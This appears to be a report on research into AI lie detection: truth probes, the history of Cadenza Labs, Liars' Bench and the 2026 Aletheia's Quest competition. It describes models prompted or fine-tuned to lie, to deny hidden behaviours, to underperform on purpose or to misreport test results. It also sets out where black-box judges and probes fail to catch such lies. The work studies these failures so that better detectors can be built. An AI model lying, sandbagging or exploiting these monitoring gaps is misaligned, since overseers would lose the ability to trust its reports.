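Laurito and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. The toy example helps to explain why. Alice's stated opinion is the same in both texts of a pair, so clustering can detect it. But a character's beliefs change sign within the pair, as truth does, so they cancel in the averages and the normalisation does not remove them. Hänni and colleagues had proposed in their request for comments to study simulated beliefs using North Korean state news, but the Cluster-Norm paper does not include that experiment.

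In Cluster-Norm, Laurito and colleagues thank the LTFF and Manifund, a charitable funding platform, for supporting Hänni and Laurito "during part of this work". They do not name a specific grant, and Kozaronek and Kaklamanos are not co-authors. If the six-month stipends began soon after March 2023, they ended before Farquhar and colleagues published the experiments that Cluster-Norm responds to. The grant may have paid for earlier groundwork, or the thanks may refer to other support from the fund.

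### Unsupervised methods since Cluster-Norm

Burns co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and several other institutions that took a different unsupervised approach. It describes an algorithm that draws out skills a language model acquired in its initial training, without using human labels. The algorithm was competitive with training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging how helpful a response is. A chat assistant trained with it also outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. These results are much stronger than those of CCS, but the method produces a model that gives better answers, whereas the four grantees wanted to check the answers of a model that might be lying.

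In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test unsupervised methods under more realistic conditions. They also tested methods that train on easy problems in the hope that the results carry over to problems too hard for people to judge. Combining the two kinds of method or using ensembles of models or probes sometimes helped, but no technique performed reliably well on all three challenges.

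## How did the team become Cadenza Labs, and what has it done since?

The four researchers first called themselves NotodAI Research. By late 2023, when they applied for money on Manifund, they had become Cadenza Labs, a group of four SERI MATS alumni with Hänni as research lead. The application gives no date for the name change, but it lists LTFF funding from April to September 2023.

The team spent the first two months of the grant mainly on a paper with researchers at EleutherAI. This was probably the paper on VINC-S, which would link that method to the grant more firmly than Laurito's authorship alone. The team and EleutherAI also rewrote the original CCS code as an open-source library. The new version could combine probes from several layers or train a separate probe for each phrasing of a prompt. It also offered Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns a probe's scores into probabilities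 and so determines which end of the direction means "true". EleutherAI then became more interested in probes trained with labels. In September 2023 the team made its own copy of the library, because it still thought unsupervised probes had more potential for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge.

The team told donors that, apart from two early blog posts, it had mostly produced drafts, and that experiments had taken longer than planned. Since April it had been trying to find out whether its probes measured what it thought they did, a concern that Wentworth and a commenter had both raised. It had also started to study why CCS found different directions for different prompt templates, and why accuracy fell unless each template was normalised separately. The team hoped to publish a preprint on normalisation by the end of the year. Cluster-Norm, which appeared in July 2024,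 seems to be the late result of that plan, which makes it more likely that the stipends paid for some of its groundwork.

### Money and people after the grant

Cadenza Labs asked donors for at least three months' salaries for four people. Its full goal was six months of salaries, office space and computing for five. Manifund's *cadenza labs* page lists eight donations totaling $7,710, including one of $5,000. At the pay rate implied by an even split of the LTFF's grant, this would have paid one of the four for about five weeks. In its closing report on Manifund, the group said it received only a small part of what it wanted. It spent the money on a stay for two people at FAR Labs, an AI safety workspace in Berkeley, and on computing and conference costs.

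The group had also applied to the LTFF again at the end of October 2023, which was a poor time to do so. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's bar for grants had peaked around September, and the fund also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability because other funders were now supporting it. Their report describes only a few of the 141 grants from this period, none of them to Cadenza Labs. But 25 grantees asked to remain anonymous and 13 asked for no public report, so this doesn't rule out a second grant. Laurito and colleagues thank the LTFF but give no date, so their thanks don't show whether there was one.

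Hänni's research moved towards the theory of how networks compute. With Jake Mendel, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan, Hänni wrote *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Earlier models of superposition mostly explained storage, whereas this paper studies calculation. It describes a single layer that takes in many yes-or-no features and computes whether both features in a pair are present. The layer can do this for many more pairs than it has neurons. This matters for probes because a probe looks for one feature in activations that many features share. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), a later paper on the limits of such networks, cites the work.

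Kozaronek, a former MATS scholar, now works at AI Safety Connect, according to MATS's page *Kay Kozaronek*. The organisation brings diplomats and AI safety specialists together at events such as those of the United Nations. Kaklamanos was still presenting the team's research in September 2023, at two events, including a data science summer school in Göttingen. None of Kozaronek, Kaklamanos or Hänni is listed as an organiser of Cadenza Labs' 2026 competition.

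Laurito now leads the group's research while studying for a PhD in Germany. Cadenza Labs' competition website, *Aletheia's Quest*, lists three other researchers. Kieron Kretschmar is a doctoral researcher at the University of Stuttgart who studies whether models can detect when they are being tested. Jord Nguyen previously held research fellowships at Pivotal Research and Apart Research. Sharan Maiya, a PhD student at Cambridge, co-wrote Cluster-Norm. The closing report credits three SPAR students with work on that paper, so Maiya probably came to the group through SPAR, a programme that pairs students with AI safety researchers.

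### Why the group began testing lie detectors

The four grantees had wanted a probe for truth because it might expose a model that was lying, but the tests of CCS and Cluster-Norm gave little indication of how well it would detect lying. In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and Maiya, with S. Marks, published Liars' Bench, a set of tests to measure this.

Such a test needs a definition of lying that researchers can apply to a language model. *Red Team*, Cadenza Labs' March 2026 call for new test data, follows the philosopher Don Fallis in defining a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. The model's belief is whatever it states consistently when it is not under pressure to lie.

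Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The researchers ask it the same question several times in a neutral setting. The original statement was a lie if the model reliably answers "Canberra" and a mistake if it reliably answers "Sydney". If the answers vary, the model has no stable belief for the statement to contradict. Sometimes the conversation itself provides evidence of what the model believes. For example, a model that reports that its code works right after receiving a failed test result is lying, whatever it says elsewhere.

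This definition avoids a problem in the DLK paper, which scored a probe against correct answers instead of the model's beliefs. But it depends on the model answering honestly in the neutral setting. A model that consistently lied about some subject would give the same false answer there, and the researchers would record the lie as a sincere mistake.

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 labelled lies and honest responses, divided into seven datasets. Four open-weight models generated the responses themselves, which matters for detectors that read activations because a model processing someone else's false sentence may not be in the same internal state as a model that is lying.

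The benchmark classifies lies by what the model is lying about and why. A model may lie about the world or about itself, including its abilities, past actions and private information. It may lie because something in the conversation encourages it to, or because training has made it prone to lying. The examples below are illustrations and don't come from the benchmark.

| | The conversation encourages the lie | Training produced the lie |
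|---|---|---|
| About the world | A model playing a con artist names the wrong capital | A model trained to fail geography quizzes names the wrong capital |
| About itself | A model under pressure to finish claims that its code passed the tests | A model trained to favour one company's products denies doing so |

A reader with an atlas can spot both lies in the top row without knowing anything about the model, and a reader who can see the test results can spot the code lie. But the denial in the bottom right looks just like an honest answer from a model with no such training, so a detector may not be able to tell them apart from the text alone.

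Other researchers were working on the same problem. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study for Anthropic that also appeared in November 2025, used the same definition. It compared ways of making dishonest models honest as well as ways of catching their lies. The most successful techniques were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception, neither of which requires finding a truth direction. Its co-author Sam Marks seems to be the Marks who worked on Liars' Bench.

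### The 2026 competition

Cadenza Labs' next project was a contest between people who make lies for detectors to find and people who build the detectors. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers study the internals of large models remotely. The main question was how much better a detector performs with white-box access, which includes the model's activations and weights, than with black-box access, which only lets it question the model and read its output.

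The organisers began in March 2026 by inviting proposals for datasets with new and harder kinds of lie. Cadenza Labs offered each accepted team $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing, plus $15,000 if its data met an agreed specification. Nine teams made datasets. If all nine received the full amount, the test data cost $243,000, considerably more than the LTFF had paid for the original six-month project.

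The detector competition, Aletheia's Quest, ran through July with a prize pool of $50,000. It used Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some were instructed to lie, and others had been fine-tuned in ways that changed how they lied. One fine-tuned Gemma model, for example, claimed that Somalia was a delicious type of pasta. According to EleutherAI, whose team led for most of July, 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector.

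In the black-box track, detectors could question the suspect and use a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a trusted judge. White-box detectors could also use the suspect's activations and the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Neither kind had internet access, and each detector had 30 minutes to assess 400 conversations.

EleutherAI's black-box detector worked as follows:

1. It hid the suspect's last reply and had the judge answer the user's question itself.
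2. It had the judge rewrite the suspect's reply as a plain list of factual claims, without any hedging or role-play.
3. It asked the judge whether the reply was honest or deceptive, then asked again with the two options in the opposite order, in case the judge favoured whichever came first.

For the white-box track, EleutherAI kept this method and also questioned the suspect. The detector showed the suspect its own conversation as if the suspect were auditing another model, prompted it to judge whether the last reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This comparison and the judge's verdict had equal weight. The detector also had one linear probe, but used it only when the suspect had been using tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

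The table gives scores, averaged over the three model families, on Iris and Notus, the two datasets that teams could use to compare their methods. The scores are AUROC for telling lies from honest replies. As in the VINC-S tests, guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' black-box judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best white-box probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
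| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

White-box access raised EleutherAI's mean score by only 0.019. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it correctly identifies, rose more, from 0.832 to 0.890. But much of the added information came from asking the suspect model about its own reply, and the probe contributed only a small part. This is consistent with Larsen's expectation that truth probes would improve monitoring slightly at best.

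A team from Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track, again a small gap. These scores were provisional, because the organisers planned to rank the teams on hidden test data. EleutherAI had made so many attempts on the visible datasets that differences of a few thousandths were weak evidence of how well a detector would handle new kinds of lie.

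The strength of the judge mattered a great deal. In the first week, an anonymous team using a black-box method beat every white-box entry with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, when EleutherAI had 0.71. The organisers later disqualified the team for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. A company checking its own models wouldn't be bound by that rule, but it might not have a trustworthy judge as capable as the model it wanted to check.

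### What the black-box judges were detecting

EleutherAI suspected that the judges were often checking facts rather than detecting lies. To test this, its researchers picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. They paired all 120 with the same reply, in which Gemma apologised and said it didn't know the answer. That reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, so a judge couldn't tell from the wording alone whether it was a lie.

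Three judges nevertheless scored between 0.66 and 0.76. A simpler predictor, whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly, scored about 0.82. Once the researchers took the judge's own knowledge into account, its verdicts were no better than chance. Language models learn from much of the same text, so whether one can answer a question is a good guide to whether another can.

Black-box judges are a good way to catch lies in everyday monitoring, but they fail when the model being judged has information the judge lacks, such as the tampering in the diamond-in-the-vault example. Success on trivia therefore doesn't show that they can replace methods that look inside a model.

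EleutherAI's team trained more than ten white-box linear probes, mostly by taking the difference between average activations for lies and for honest replies. The probes often worked well on the training data but did no better than chance on the competition's datasets. Afterwards the researchers tested five probes on a much broader collection of deceptive behaviour. Each did very well on at least one dataset, but each also gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies on at least one other. This counts against the original hope of a single truth direction that works everywhere, although these probes were trained on labelled lies, not with CCS.

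EleutherAI also questioned the test data. The organisers' simple judge had nearly solved Iris before the competition began, so high scores there mean little. Notus was harder, but most of the lies in its practice data were plain factual errors, such as a claim that hydrogen's atomic number is 2. An AI agent working on a long task could mislead people without any such error, for instance by leaving out a failed experiment, and the competition's definition doesn't count an omission as a lie.

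EleutherAI thought the definition was also too broad, because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. One response in Liars' Bench correctly places Ankara in Turkey, introduces a deceptive answer for the sake of the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie under the definition, but nobody reading the whole response would be deceived. Leaving out intention makes labelling easier, because researchers can measure a model's beliefs by asking it questions but have no comparable test for its intentions. However, it also means a detector can be scored as correct for flagging harmless role-play.

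### Lies that models learn in training

A few weeks before the competition, researchers outside Cadenza Labs tested four detectors on both prompted and trained lies. For prompted lies, they used instructions, role-play and pressure to make 31 models give false answers to trivia questions that they could answer correctly. For trained lies, they fine-tuned 13 models with hidden behaviours. Some used knowledge of the user's gender in their answers but denied having it, and others deliberately did badly at maths. These models wrote about the behaviour in their chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer, which gave the researchers evidence that the denials were lies.

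Three of the detectors did not read the chain of thought: an existing activation probe, a new probe that read the model's activations after a question about whether it had lied, and a detector that used the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions. On prompted lies, their median balanced accuracies were between 0.81 and 0.85. On trained lies, they fell to 0.52 for the existing probe, 0.65 for the new probe and 0.50 for the third detector. The fourth detector, a judge that read the chain of thought, still scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the researchers had built the models to reveal their beliefs there, which gave the judge something close to the answers.

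Fine-tuning seems to have caused the new probe's failure. The probe worked well when the researchers prompted models to tell the same gender-related lies, and it failed only on models fine-tuned to tell them. The other two failed in both cases, so the kind of lie may have been the problem for them.

Aletheia's Quest also included models trained to lie. EleutherAI's high scores there most likely differ from these results because the models were lying about different things. A judge can check a claim about hydrogen against what it has learned, but it has no independent information about whether another model is hiding something about that model's behaviour. The organisers' baselines in the competition also appear to have included a version of the new probe, with a mean AUROC of only 0.565. A probe that had done well on prompted lies could therefore be close to useless even on simple factual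 lies.

Better test data may be hard to make. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore include only lies that some method has exposed, whether through neutral questions, evidence in the conversation or the chain of thought. A model that hid its belief from all of these would be the most important to catch, but its lies would be labelled as honest replies or left out of the dataset.
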